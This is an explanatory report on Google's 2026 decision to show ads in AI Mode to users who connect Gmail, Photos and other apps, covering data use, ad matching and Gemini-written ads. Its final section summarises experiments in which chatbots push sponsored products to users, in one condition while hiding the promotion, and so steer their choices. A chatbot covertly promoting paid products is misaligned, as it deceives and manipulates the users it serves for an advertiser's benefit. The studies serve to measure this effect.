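# Google's decision to show ads in AI Mode to people who use Personal Intelligence

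## What AI Mode and Personal Intelligence do

AI Mode is the part of Google Search that answers questions in a conversation, and Personal Intelligence is an optional feature that lets AI Mode use a person's Gmail, Google Photos and some other Google apps. In March 2026 Google said that people who connected their apps would not see ads in AI Mode, but in October it confirmed that they would see ads. A privacy policy in force since 16 October also lets Google use some of the data these people share to personalise ads, as Sood reported in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (2026).

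Much of the coverage treated these changes as one. *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data* (Sattelberg, 2026) presented the targeting, at least in its headline, as a result of having Personal Intelligence switched on. But whether ads appear next to an answer is a separate question from what information Google uses to choose them, and neither settles what an advertiser learns or what a person agreed to by connecting an app. All four depend on what happens to a query after someone types it.

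### Links, AI Mode and the Gemini app

An ordinary Google search returns a ranked list of web pages, and the person opens a few and compares them. AI Mode, which has its own tab next to Images, Videos and Shopping, returns a written answer with supporting links. The person can then ask a follow-up question without starting again.

AI Mode relies mainly on two mechanisms, which *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) takes from Google's documentation for website owners. In the first, which Google calls query fan-out, the model splits a request into many related searches and runs them at the same time. Google's example is a question about a lawn full of weeds, which becomes separate searches on herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals, and prevention. Nick Fox, Google's senior vice president for knowledge and information, has said that a single request can lead to tens, hundreds or even thousands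 of searches. The second mechanism is grounding, also known as retrieval-augmented generation. Google's ranking systems fetch relevant pages, and the model writes its answer from them instead of relying only on its training data.

Google's AI Mode does most of the choosing that readers would do themselves on a page of links, so whatever shapes its answer matters more than it would on a list. People also tend to reveal more in a conversation than in a search box. By the third follow-up about a holiday, a person may well have mentioned the dates, the budget and the ages of the children.

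Google started AI Mode on 5 March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers in the United States. By May 2026, it had more than a billion monthly users, according to Google's *A new era for AI Search*. Some of them may have reached it without looking for it. Google puts AI Overviews, short AI-written summaries, at the top of many ordinary results pages, and a person who asks a follow-up question there now goes straight to AI Mode.

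The reversal on ads concerns AI Mode. The Gemini app, Google's general-purpose chatbot, is a separate product, although the models that write AI Mode's answers are also called Gemini. Personal Intelligence is available in both products and in the version of Gemini in Google's Chrome browser, but the apps it can use differ. The chatbot's product page, Google's *Personal Intelligence*, lists Search and YouTube as well as Gmail and Photos, and the chatbot can also use what it has learned from earlier chats.

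### From a question to a personalised answer

Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026) gives the example of someone whose device has stopped working and who doesn't remember which model it is. If they have connected Gmail and describe the fault, AI Mode can find the exact model on the emailed purchase receipt and give steps for that model, such as how to restart it or reset it to factory settings. Without Gmail connected, they would get general advice or have to find the model number first.

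After a person makes a request, AI Mode searches the person's own data and combines what it finds with material from the web in its answer. Google describes the search in a little more detail on its help page for connecting apps. When a person asks for restaurants for a coming trip, the models might look through emails and photos for the hotel reservation, the flight itinerary and the restaurants the person visited on earlier trips. They summarise what they find and recommend places near the hotel.

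Much of what the system uses to answer questions is derived data, meaning the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Google's systems make from emails, photos or files. But Google acknowledges on the same page that when an email is short, or especially relevant to the question, the "summary" may be the email itself.

Google doesn't explain there how the system decides which emails are relevant, or whether it uses personal details when choosing which web searches to run or only later, when writing the answer. An example from the January launch suggests that it can use them when choosing searches. In Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*, a person asks for a new coat for a trip. AI Mode gets the destination and timing, Chicago in March, from the flight confirmation in Gmail and the preferred brands from past purchases, then suggests windproof coats. The person didn't have to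 type "Chicago", "March" or "windproof", and it is hard to see how the system could find windproof coats without searching for something similar.

Photos require more guesswork than receipts or flight confirmations, which record facts. In another of the launch examples, AI Mode adds an old-fashioned ice cream parlour to a family's itinerary because their photo library has many selfies with ice cream. The family may love ice cream, or the selfies may all come from a single hot week. Google warned at the launch that its systems might connect unrelated topics or misread the context, and it asked people to correct mistakes with a follow-up message or a thumbs-down. It gave no figure for how often mistakes happen.

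A person may struggle to tell which parts of an answer came from their own data. According to Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026), Google will soon add a "Personalization" icon below tailored answers to show the context AI Mode used. People will also be able to correct that context in the conversation, for example by writing that they are no longer vegetarian.

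These examples come from Google, so they are better evidence of what it wants the feature to do than of how well the feature works. Many involve shopping. Besides the coat, there are bags to match a new pair of shoes, and the launch post opens its case for the feature with a story about Robby Stein, the vice president of product for Google Search, who had just bought sneakers. AI Mode suggested a new style from the same brand, and he bought that too. Google was therefore presenting the feature as a way to help people decide what to buy well before it announced any ads for people with connected apps.

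### Who can use it, and with which apps

Google launched Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app on 14 January 2026 and added it to AI Mode on 22 January, the date of Android Authority's *Google Search now knows what you did last summer* (2026). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Gains Personal Intelligence In AI Mode* (2026) described the move as expected, but sooner than its writer had thought. Google initially labelled the AI Mode feature an experiment and limited it to English-language users in the United States who subscribed to AI Pro or AI Ultra.

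On 17 March, Google dropped the subscription requirement for Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in the United States and began extending the feature to free users of the Gemini app and Gemini in Chrome. Paying subscribers in the rest of the world got it in AI Mode on 6 May (jetstream.blog, *AI Mode “Personal Intelligence” Goes Global*, 2026). On 19 May, at its annual developer conference, Google opened it without a subscription in nearly 200 countries and territories and 98 languages.

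When Google made its statement in March, only people in the United States could connect apps to AI Mode. By October the feature had reached most of the world, so the reversal affected far more people than the original assurance had. At the end of October, Sood (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* that Google was extending the ads to ten more countries, including India, Australia and Canada, with others to follow later in the year. AI Mode probably still carries no ads in many other countries where people can connect Gmail.

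To use the feature, a person must be at least 18 and signed in to a personal Google Account. In the first, US-only phase, Google also required two settings, Web & App Activity (which saves a person's searches and other activity) and Search personalisation. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (anoni.net community, 2026) reports that Google's list of supported regions included Taiwan, Hong Kong, Macau, Japan, South Korea and Singapore on 1 November, but that people in some regions cannot connect Google Photos.

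Google excludes Workspace accounts for businesses, enterprises and schools from Personal Intelligence. The name can be confusing, because "Workspace" also refers to the group of Google apps that includes Gmail, Calendar and Drive. A person with an ordinary free account has had to press "Connect" beside "Google Workspace" to link Gmail.

A connected app is a Google app, such as Gmail or Photos, that a person has allowed Search or Gemini to draw on. The list for AI Mode has grown steadily:

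| App | Status in AI Mode | What AI Mode can draw on, in Google's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gmail | Since January 2026 | Receipts, hotel bookings, flight confirmations |
| Google Photos | Since January 2026, though not in every region | Past trips, hobbies, tastes |
| Google Calendar | Promised in May, available by November | Personal context for tailored answers |
| Google Wallet | Rolling out since 23 November | Spending, linked cards and their rewards |
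| Google Drive | Announced on 23 November as weeks away | Documents, spreadsheets and PDFs, for instance at tax time |
| Gemini app | Announced on 23 November as weeks away | Ideas that a person has begun to explore in the chatbot |

The last three come from Stein's (2026) post, *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours*. Wallet is the most likely to make people nervous, because they keep their payment cards there. Schenck (2026) stressed in *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence* that the connection lets AI Mode read information about spending but gives it no access to the money. Google likewise told users that AI Mode cannot move, manage or invest their funds. This addresses the fear of an AI system emptying an account, but the information is just as revealing, and a record of what somebody spends is about as good a guide as Google could get to what they might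 buy next.

The permission also applies outside AI Mode. Google describes the connection on its help page as one to "Search services", which include Search, Maps, Shopping, News, Flights, Hotels and Translate. Connecting is optional, and users can disconnect in their account settings.

### How Google sells search ads

Google sells ads in Search through an auction that it runs each time a search could show them. Advertisers decide in advance what kinds of search they want to reach and the most they will pay for a click. Google then ranks the competing ads by combining each bid with an estimate of the ad's quality, which covers how likely people are to click, how well the ad fits the search and how useful the page behind it is. A simplified score is the bid multiplied by the predicted click rate. Suppose one shoe shop bids $2 and Google expects 5% of viewers to click on its ad, while a rival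 bids $4 and Google expects 2%. The scores are 0.10 and 0.08, so the first shop gets the better place despite its lower bid. It pays just enough to stay ahead of the rival, which is 0.08 ÷ 0.05, or $1.60, and it pays only when somebody clicks. Google's real formula has more inputs and some minimum thresholds. Because Google earns nothing from an ad that nobody clicks, information that helps it predict who will click is worth money.

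Google chooses contextual ads based on the current question and answer. For example, someone who asks about running shoes sees an ad for running shoes. Personalised ads also depend on what Google knows or infers about the person, such as an interest in marathons evident from months of earlier searches. As a rough test, two strangers who type the same question in the same town at the same moment should get the same contextual ads, but their personalised ads may differ.

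The test no longer works with Personal Intelligence, because the two strangers no longer get the same answer. One of them asks about coats and gets an answer about windproof coats for Chicago because of a flight confirmation in Gmail. If Google picks an ad for windproof coats based only on that answer, the ad is contextual by the definition above, even though it would not have appeared without the email.

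## What Google said in March and in October 2026

In March 2026, a Google spokesperson told the trade press that the company showed no ads in AI Mode to people who had connected their apps. A flight confirmation in Gmail, for example, could not lead to a coat ad there. Google reversed this policy in October. The reversal did not quite break a promise, because the spokesperson had said only that nothing was changing "right now". But people who connected Gmail that spring still have a fair complaint, which is more about their data than about the ads.

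### The March statement

Google's statement appeared around 17 March in Search Engine Land, a news site for people who work in search marketing. Mean CEO's *Google says AI Mode stays ad-free for Personal Intelligence users*, a post on a start-up founder's blog, relays the site's report. It says that people who had connected their apps to AI Mode saw no ads, and that this was not changing "right now". Google was still testing ads on other AI Mode users in the United States. The words "right now" matter because they limit the statement to the present, but the blog quotes them second-hand.

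According to the same post, Google also hinted that ads might eventually reach connected users. The ads' relevance would depend on the query, the context of the response and the person's interests. The post's account of the hint doesn't mention emails or photos.

The statement covered only AI Mode, so it gave no assurance about ads on ordinary results pages. The Gemini app had no ads at the time, according to the news digest *google is not ruling out ads in gemini*, so the statement made no difference there. It described the experience of American users, since only they could connect apps to AI Mode at that point.

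That group was about to grow because the feature had become free in the U.S., as Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Mode’s Personal Intelligence Now Free In U.S* reported. Any adult there with a personal account could now connect Gmail and use AI Mode without ads. Oddly, someone who kept their inbox private might see ads that someone who opened it to Google would not.

Google was fairly open about wanting ads in AI search. The digest summarises an interview from the first months of 2026 in which Google's representative was confident that the company could build "incredibly useful, relevant ads in the context of AI search". The same person called personalisation "the holy grail of Search" and described Personal Intelligence as game-changing. According to the digest, Google was developing its advertising strategy for AI Mode and doesn't sell user data to advertisers. Anyone who read the interview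 had little reason to expect AI Mode to stay free of ads for connected users, but most people who pressed "Connect" probably hadn't read it.

### The October confirmation and the privacy policy

The German trade press was covering the October reversal by the morning of the 17th, when Dobler (2026) reported in *Google testet AI-Mode-Anzeigen mit Daten aus Gmail und Fotos* that Google was testing AI Mode ads that use hints from Gmail, Calendar and Photos. AI Mode can draw on those apps only after a person connects them. If Dobler is right, the March arrangement had therefore ended by then, at least for the people in the test.

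The new privacy policy had taken effect a day earlier, replacing a version dated 1 October. It attracted attention about a week later, when Sood wrote about it early on 23 October and Sattelberg followed that afternoon. Slashdot relayed the story on 25 October in *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search* (2026). On 27 October, Osmundson's *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (2026) explained to advertisers what the update meant for their campaigns.

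| Date in 2026 | Event | What it concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 17 March | A spokesperson says connected users see no ads in AI Mode, and that this is not changing "right now" | Whether ads appear |
| 16 October | A new privacy policy takes effect | What data Google may use for ads |
| 17 October | Dobler reports a test of AI Mode ads that use hints from connected apps | Both |
| 23 October | Sood and Sattelberg report the policy change | What data Google may use for ads |
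| 28 October | Google's plan to take AI Mode ads to more countries becomes public | Whether ads appear |

Google confirmed the ads and changed its policy around the same time, but it could have done either without the other. It could have left the policy alone and shown connected users ads chosen only from their questions. It could also have changed the policy and kept ads out of those users' AI Mode answers, since the policy only sets out what Google may do.

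The headlines blurred this last point. Slashdot's headline said that Gmail and Photos data "could be used" for targeted ads, which fairly describes a permission. Sattelberg's said that Google "will target" ads with the data, although the article's opening says more carefully that the update "suggests" it. Sood's summary called the update a clarification, which makes it sound as if Google had only spelled out something it could already do, but the headline above it called the change an exception.

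Of these reports, only Dobler's describes Google using the data, in a test. It is therefore the most important for judging what had changed for users by mid-October, but it is a single trade report.

### A test, and in which countries

The test can have reached only a fraction of the people with connected apps. By October, people in most of the world could connect Gmail, but AI Mode had ads only in the United States. On 29 October, Sood was still warning readers in other countries that they would soon see ads.

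*Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google was expanding the ads to Australia, Canada, India, Kenya, Malaysia, New Zealand, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and Singapore, with Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom to follow before the end of the year. With the United States, that makes fourteen countries, none of them in the European Union. Dobler's German readers could connect their apps, but Germany was not on the list for ads.

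This expansion covers AI Mode ads in general. It shows where connected users could see ads, but not whether Google has decided to show ads to them in each of those countries. A person in Toronto who has connected Gmail may now see the same ads as people there who haven't, or Google may be withholding ads from that person for a while, as it did with connected users in the United States until the autumn.

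For connected users, the October change is best described as a test in the United States, of unknown size, that Google has said will lead to ads. Calling it a test is not very reassuring, because in March AI Mode ads for Americans who had not connected their apps were also only a test, and seven months later Google was taking those ads to ten more countries.

### Did Google break a promise?

The charge holds only if Google committed in March to keeping ads away from connected users, people had good reason to rely on that commitment, it still applied in October, and the October change broke it.

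Describing a current practice is different from committing to continue it. Suppose a café owner says in March, "We don't charge for refills at the moment," and starts charging in June. The March statement was true, and the owner has broken no commitment. Charging in June would break one if the owner had said, "Refills will stay free all year."

Google's statement is much closer to the first of these. Google reported what connected users saw at the time, and it added "right now" even to its assurance that nothing was changing. It used firmer language about the same feature in its January launch post, where it called connecting Gmail and Photos "strictly opt-in" and told people that they could "always" turn the connection off. Google probably chose both "always" and "right now" with some care. If it removed the off switch, it would struggle to answer a charge that it had broken a promise.

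"This is not changing right now" also suggests that no change is under way, so the spokesperson's statement would have been misleading, though literally true, if Google had already scheduled ads for connected users. The hint about eventual ads and the interview are both evidence that Google was not hiding its intentions, but neither shows whether the company had a date in mind. Only Google's internal plans could settle that.

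The more suspicious reading is based on the timing. Google gave its assurance about ads just as it was asking free users across the United States to connect their inboxes, when the assurance would be most useful to it. Mean CEO made this argument in March, and meant it as praise. It said Google was giving up some ad revenue in the short term to win people's trust, and was offering them a "temporary emotional contract" in which it would not immediately make money from their private data. The post offers no inside knowledge of Google's motives, so this is a guess, though a plausible one. Even though Mean CEO admired the arrangement, it expected it to be temporary, and its answer to whether the ad-free treatment would last forever was "Probably not".

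Google gave no end date for the arrangement and guaranteed no minimum period. If the statement had been a commitment, the missing end date would help the critics, because people would normally expect an open-ended commitment to last until the company withdrew it with fair notice. The missing date matters much less for a description, which goes out of date when the practice changes. Dobler's report came about seven months after the statement. By then "right now" had plausibly expired, but many people would still have remembered connecting their apps on the understanding that there were no ads.

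Whether those people were entitled to rely on the statement depends partly on which version they saw. The full version included the qualification "right now", but headlines often left it out. Mean CEO's title says that AI Mode "stays" ad-free for these users, which sounds like a lasting arrangement, and "right now" appears only in the body of the post. Google isn't responsible for other people's headlines, but it could have expected a two-word qualification to be dropped as the statement spread from a marketing site to the general public.

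In March, Google was testing ads on people who had not connected their apps, but not on those who had. Google's quoted statements from that month don't give a reason for the difference. Users could naturally have concluded that Google thought ads didn't belong next to answers built from someone's email. That reason would have applied equally in October, when the emails were no less private. But Google may instead have been introducing ads one group at a time and leaving the most sensitive group until last, and the October decision makes this explanation look more likely.

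Fewer people can claim to have relied on the statement than the coverage might suggest. They include Americans who connected their apps between March and October, and perhaps subscribers who had connected earlier and chose to stay connected. In other countries, AI Mode had no ads for anyone, whether or not they had connected their apps. When ads arrive in India or Canada, connected users there will lose an ad-free service that unconnected users also had.

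Google's best answer to people who connected their apps because the feature had no ads is that they can disconnect them now that ads are coming. On the day it opened the feature to free users, Google stressed that people choose "if and when" to connect apps such as Gmail and Photos. This is a good answer about the ads, since a person who disconnects is in roughly the position of someone who never connected. It is a weaker answer about data because, as Sood reported, information that Google has already saved may remain in a person's Search Services History after they disconnect an app.

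Read literally, the March statement was about whether ads would appear, so showing a connected user any ad in AI Mode departs from it, even an ad chosen only from the user's question. The quoted part of the statement didn't say that Google would never use Gmail or Photos data for advertising. The new privacy policy changes what Google may do with that data, which doesn't contradict a statement about where ads appear, so Google can fairly say that critics are wrong to cite the March statement against the policy.

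However, this defence misses how the two questions are connected. As long as connected users saw no ads in AI Mode, their email could not be used to choose ads there, so their data had that protection without Google having to say anything about data. A person who connected Gmail in April may well have cared little about seeing an occasional sponsored result but a great deal about whether their inbox had influenced it. In October, Google removed the protection, and whether email could influence the ads became an urgent question for the first time. In March, Google had hinted only at ads based on users' queries, the answers and their interests, and few people would have taken a word as vague as "interests" to include what Google had found in their email.

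## How ads are placed in AI Mode answers and told apart from them

Ads in AI Mode are labeled "Sponsored" and usually appear below the answer, though since August 2026 some have appeared inside it. Google chooses them from businesses' existing search campaigns, and businesses cannot opt a campaign out of AI Mode separately. In the newest formats, Google's Gemini model writes part of the ad as well as the answer around it, so readers depend on the label to tell them apart. In experiments with other chatbots, many people missed such labels. But ads that only appeared among a chatbot's suggestions changed far fewer choices than a chatbot that argued for the sponsored product.

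### From a small test to ads on follow-up questions

Google announced its first test of ads in AI Mode on 21 May 2025. Google (2025) told advertisers that ads might appear "below and integrated into" the answers where relevant. In its example, a person asks how to build a website for a small business with limited resources, gets a step-by-step guide, and may also see an ad for a website builder. The test covered desktop and mobile users in the United States, and the ads had "Sponsored" labels from the start, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Come To AI Mode & AI Overviews Desktop* reported.

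That November, Brodie Clark, who tracks changes to Google's results pages, posted examples of sponsored cards at the end of AI Mode answers. 9to5Google's *Google AI Mode is still testing showing ads in search results* interpreted them as a gradual rollout, then added Google's reply that they were part of the May test and nothing had changed. Google had recently announced an easier way to hide sponsored results on ordinary results pages, but Clark's pictures of AI Mode didn't seem to show a "hide" button.

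Dan Taylor, Google's vice president of global ads, had said that people hold longer conversations in AI Mode, so an ad that comes too early feels "intrusive" and creates "a trust problem", according to PPC Land's *Google unveils shopping ads in AI Mode doubling down on conversational commerce*. Google still went ahead with shopping ads for AI Mode in February 2026, and in May it announced ad formats that Gemini helps write.

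In late August, Clark first found a carousel of Shopping ads, a row of product cards that people can swipe through, inside an AI Mode answer. There was another ad unit at the bottom. *Google AI Mode Inline Shopping Carousel Ads & Single Ad Unit* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that he later found a single product ad inside an answer as well. Google had mentioned "integrated" ads fifteen months earlier, so this was not very surprising, but readers could no longer assume that all ads came after the answer.

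On 28 October, Google announced that it was expanding the ads to ten more countries. The expansion covers ads in English, according to *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode To 10+ Countries, Adds Multiturn Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). All ten countries are among the twelve where ads can appear inside AI Overviews, as listed on Google's help page *About ads and AI Overviews*. The other two are the United States, which already had AI Mode ads, and Indonesia. Google seems to be starting with countries where it already sells ads inside AI-written summaries.

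The same announcement introduced multi-turn ads, which are sponsored results shown with the answer to a follow-up question. They are available only in the United States. Sood's example is a person who searches for a laptop, asks AI Mode to narrow the choice to models under $1,000, and sees ads with the second answer too.

Barry Schwartz, who edits Search Engine Roundtable, tested AI Mode with a series of follow-up questions on 6 November. *Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads* (Schwartz, 2026) includes a screenshot with ads after both his opening question and a follow-up, and reports more ads on his third and fourth follow-ups. *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) describes the screenshot in detail. Schwartz asked which foldable phone to get. AI Mode named five phones, compared them in a table, and asked whether he used an iPhone or an Android phone. Below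 the answer was a sponsored unit with four product cards, one for a Motorola phone and three for versions of Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold 8. Schwartz replied that he loved iPhones and asked whether "the duo", Apple's foldable phone, needed a case. AI Mode recommended one and listed two of Apple's, at $79 and $129. Four more sponsored cards followed, including a $45.99 leather case from a brand called Vyrloom.

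AI Mode asked a question that drew out the preference for iPhones, and the next set of ads matched that preference. The screenshot shows a "Sign in" button, so Schwartz doesn't appear to have been signed in, and the ads wouldn't have drawn on a connected inbox. A conversation can give Google enough information to choose relevant ads without access to a person's email.

### How often the ads appear

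Two turns of that conversation contained eight ads. A few days earlier, Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode With Four Ads*, had passed on a screenshot of four ads in the answer to one query. He generally expected one or two, and sometimes three. He wasn't sure this was new, and noted that ordinary results pages have officially had up to four ads since 2016. On 12 November, Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*, also reported four sponsored placements in one answer, in connection with new ads for local retailers.

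These sightings show that Google can place that many ads, but they come from people who look for ads and ask about things to buy. *Google AI Mode Shows Ads On 1 In 3 Commercial Keywords* (Southern, 2026) reported a broader analysis in July. It found text ads on nearly a third of commercial keywords, which are search phrases that suggest an interest in buying something.

The figure of a third covers only keywords the analysts treated as commercial. The share across all AI Mode answers is probably much lower, because many questions have nothing to do with shopping. But the analysis counted only text ads, and it came out before the Shopping carousel moved inside the answers and before multi-turn ads. Someone comparing phones in November could well have seen ads more often than in a third of answers. The result also depends on which keywords the analysts chose, and people tend to ask AI Mode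 full questions instead of typing keywords. The figure is a useful rough estimate for the summer of 2026, but it is probably out of date.

### How an ad reaches an answer

In 2025, Google made three kinds of existing campaign eligible for AI Mode, so advertisers don't have to create a special one. In a Performance Max campaign, the business supplies text, pictures and a goal, and Google decides where to run the ads. Shopping campaigns use a retailer's list of products and prices. Search campaigns, which use keywords, qualified only if the advertiser had chosen broad match.

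Broad match lets Google show an ad on searches that are related to a keyword but may not contain it. Under exact match, an ad for the keyword "pool vacuum" appears only on searches that mean the same thing. Phrase match also allows searches that include that meaning along with other details. A question about why a pool has turned green wouldn't trigger the ad under exact or phrase match, but it might under broad match.

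Google explains on its AI Overviews page that its AI summaries tend to answer complex questions, which advertisers are less likely to have picked as keywords. This problem is probably worse in AI Mode, because searches there are longer and a photo has no exact wording to bid on. According to Google figures in PPC Land's *Google's new AI search ad formats reshape how brands reach buyers*, AI Mode searches are on average three times as long as traditional ones, and one in six uses voice or images.

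Google also offers advertisers AI Max, an optional set of features for Search campaigns that can match ads to searches without keywords. After the company's May 2026 event, Ginny Marvin, Google's liaison to advertisers, told them they didn't need AI Max for their ads to appear in AI answers, Search Engine Land reported. By September, Google was also loosening the broad match rule by testing exact match and phrase match ads in AI Mode for users who show clear, direct intent, according to *Google tests traditional Search campaigns in AI Mode* (Adegbola, 2026).

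When someone asks a question, Google's systems first judge whether an ad is appropriate. Google explains in a help page, which Schwartz quotes, that ads can appear when "a search or conversation has commercial relevance". The word "conversation" matters for multi-turn ads because a follow-up such as "which is lighter?" has little commercial meaning without the earlier question about laptops.

The next step is matching, which Google describes most fully for AI Overviews. An ad can appear inside an Overview only if it fits both the person's question and the Overview's text. In Google's example, someone asks why their pool is green and how to clean it, and the suggestions in the Overview are testing the water, removing debris or vacuuming. Google can then show an ad for pool vacuum cleaners. The person never mentioned a vacuum, so the ad depends on text that Google's model wrote.

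AI Mode probably works in much the same way, since it uses the same kinds of campaign and can also place ads inside the answer. If so, the answer comes first and the ad is based on it, as a reader would want. But anything that influences the answer could then influence the ad too, so the flight confirmation in Gmail could lead to an ad for windproof coats.

The ads that fit then compete in Google's auction. Google excludes some subjects from ads in AI Overviews, including alcohol, gambling, finance, healthcare and politics. Its help page lists these exclusions only for AI Overviews, though they would plausibly apply in AI Mode too.

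Finally, Google labels the winning ads and places them below or inside the answer. In Schwartz's test, each unit of four cards had one "Sponsored" label. The first unit came after the standard warning that AI can make mistakes and a row of feedback icons, which marked the end of the answer. However, the heading above the cards, "You might consider these related products:", sounds like more of the assistant's advice. Once Schwartz asked his second question, the first unit was in the middle of the conversation.

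### What advertisers can control and see

Rijo reported that eligible campaigns enter AI Mode automatically and that advertisers cannot remove them from it while keeping them in ordinary search. Google likewise does not let advertisers opt out of AI Overviews or choose to appear only there. Until September, advertisers could presumably avoid AI Mode by using only exact and phrase match in Search campaigns, but this will no longer work if Google's test of showing those ads in AI Mode becomes permanent.

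Google doesn't break down its reports to advertisers by conversation turn, so a shoe shop can't learn whether its ad followed a person's first question or their fourth. According to Rijo, Google has published nothing on how often multi-turn ads run or how they perform at each turn. Google counts ads in AI Overviews among "Top Ads" and doesn't report them separately.

Advertisers have search terms reports, which list searches that led to their ads. Kerhoas (2026), in *AI search activity is nearly invisible in Google Ads search terms reports*, looked for signs of AI search in the reports of more than 400 Google Ads accounts. If AI Mode queries are three times as long as ordinary ones, the queries in the reports should have become longer as AI Mode grew. Kerhoas found no clear shift toward longer queries.

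One possible explanation is that Google leaves rare searches out of the reports, and long conversational questions are nearly always rare. Another is that most of the accounts' ads were still appearing on ordinary results pages. The analysis doesn't show which is right, but in both cases advertisers can't use these reports to check what Google tells them about AI Mode. Users benefit from this, because a shop can't learn much about them without seeing their questions.

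### Where Gemini writes part of the ad

In an ordinary text or Shopping ad, the wording and product details generally come from the advertiser's campaign. The formats in Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) give Gemini a larger part:

| Format | Where it appears | Gemini's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversational Discovery ad | AI Mode | Tailors the ad to the question and adds an explanation of the product |
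| Highlighted Answer | In a list of recommendations in AI Mode | Adds an explanation of the product |
| Direct Offer | In an AI Mode answer | Puts together a deal, such as a bundle, from promotions the business supplies |
| AI-powered Shopping ad | Elsewhere in Search | Explains why the product may suit the person |
| Business Agent for Leads | Inside an ad elsewhere in Search | Answers questions in a chat, using the business's website |

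Practical Ecommerce's *Takeaways on Google's New AI Ad Features* describes screenshots of the AI Mode ad formats with real brands. They show a bedding deal from Wayfair, a Pura fragrance diffuser in a Conversational Discovery ad, and the language app Duolingo as a Highlighted Answer. In Google's example of the Conversational Discovery format, a person wants their home to smell like a spa or a rainy forest. Gemini selects the product features that match this request and writes the ad around them.

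Google calls the explanation in the first two formats an "independent AI explainer". Gemini evaluates information about the product, and Google shows the result next to the advertiser's material. Both appear under the "Sponsored" label. Google argues that this independence "ensures transparency and builds trust".

Google describes the formats differently to advertisers. On the sales page *Ads in AI Mode*, it promises ads that "explain exactly why your product is the best answer to a question". An independent reviewer would sometimes conclude that the product isn't the best answer. The two descriptions could both be true if Gemini writes an explainer only when the product suits the question. But an explanation that appears only when it is favourable is closer to a sales pitch than to a review, even if it is accurate.

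Google doesn't say in its announcement that payment can affect the rest of the answer, and it uses the word "independent" to describe the explainer inside the ad. Google's account of matching suggests that payment for an ad below the answer doesn't affect the text above it. Highlighted Answers are harder to classify because payment affects which items are on a list within the answer. When AI Mode lists language apps for a trip, for example, an advertiser's app can appear because the advertiser won a place there. Google requires the ad to be relevant and of high quality, and it labels the entry, but somebody who overlooks the label will take the sponsored app for one of AI Mode's recommendations.

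The July keyword analysis offers some indirect evidence that Google keeps ads and answers apart. AI Mode rarely cited advertisers as sources, so buying an ad doesn't seem to bring a citation. But there might be little overlap under any policy, because shops buy ads and reviewers get cited. A company could also benefit from a favourable answer without being cited in it. A better test would be to ask AI Mode the same questions many times with an advertiser's campaign switched on and off, and compare the answers.

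A single conversation also can't show whether advertisers influence AI Mode's answers. In Schwartz's test, AI Mode recommended the Galaxy Z Fold 8 at $1,599.99, and the first set of ads offered the same phone at the same price. The match could mean that Samsung paid for the recommendation, or that Google wrote the answer first and then looked for ads to match it.

### Whether people notice the ads

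According to Google, people in AI Mode click on sponsored items in product lists at about the same rate as on unpaid ones. The company presents this as good news, and the sponsored products may simply be as relevant as the others. But the rates would also be similar if people didn't notice which items were sponsored. Schwartz was doubtful about the figure because product cards are highly visual, and he wondered whether text ads did as well.

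Researchers have tested whether people recognise ads in chatbot replies, though with chatbots other than AI Mode. In an early study, *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot built on OpenAI's models with no ads, with unlabelled ads or with labelled ads. The ads were product mentions worked into the replies. Despite the labels, 49.15% of participants noticed no ads. People often noticed a product mention but didn't think of it as advertising. They rated replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than replies with no ads, while those shown labelled ads found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive.

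AI Mode's usual ads should be much easier to spot than the ones Tang and colleagues tested. They hid the ad in the prose and put the disclosure in a corner of the screen, whereas Google puts product cards in a separate, labeled unit. The study's groups were also small, since its 179 participants were divided among the versions. The result is more relevant to Highlighted Answers, where the paid item appears among unpaid ones.

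*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a larger experiment comparing ads that are only shown to people with ads that a chatbot actively promotes. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

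| How people met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books first, no label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions, no label | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot promotes the sponsored books, no label | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot promotes them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot promotes them and conceals that it is doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

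The detection score is the share of correct answers when people named the books they thought the system had favoured. Anyone who had noticed no favouritism scored zero, and this accounted for most of the failures. Only 22.3% of people who used the openly promotional chatbot noticed any bias, but those who did usually identified the right books.

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference when the chatbot described every book neutrally. The gap between 22.4% and 26.8% was small enough to be due to chance. This comparison is the closest to a carousel of Shopping ads in AI Mode, and it suggests that such ads don't gain influence just by appearing in a conversation. The match is inexact because Google's ads have labels, which should weaken them, but Google also picks ads to suit the question, whereas Salvi and colleagues picked sponsored books at random.

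The promotional chatbot is a closer comparison for ads with an AI explainer. Adding labels and a warning at the start lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers designed the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points, so it could easily have missed a real effect of five or six. Still, more than half of the people who had been told about the promotion chose a sponsored book.

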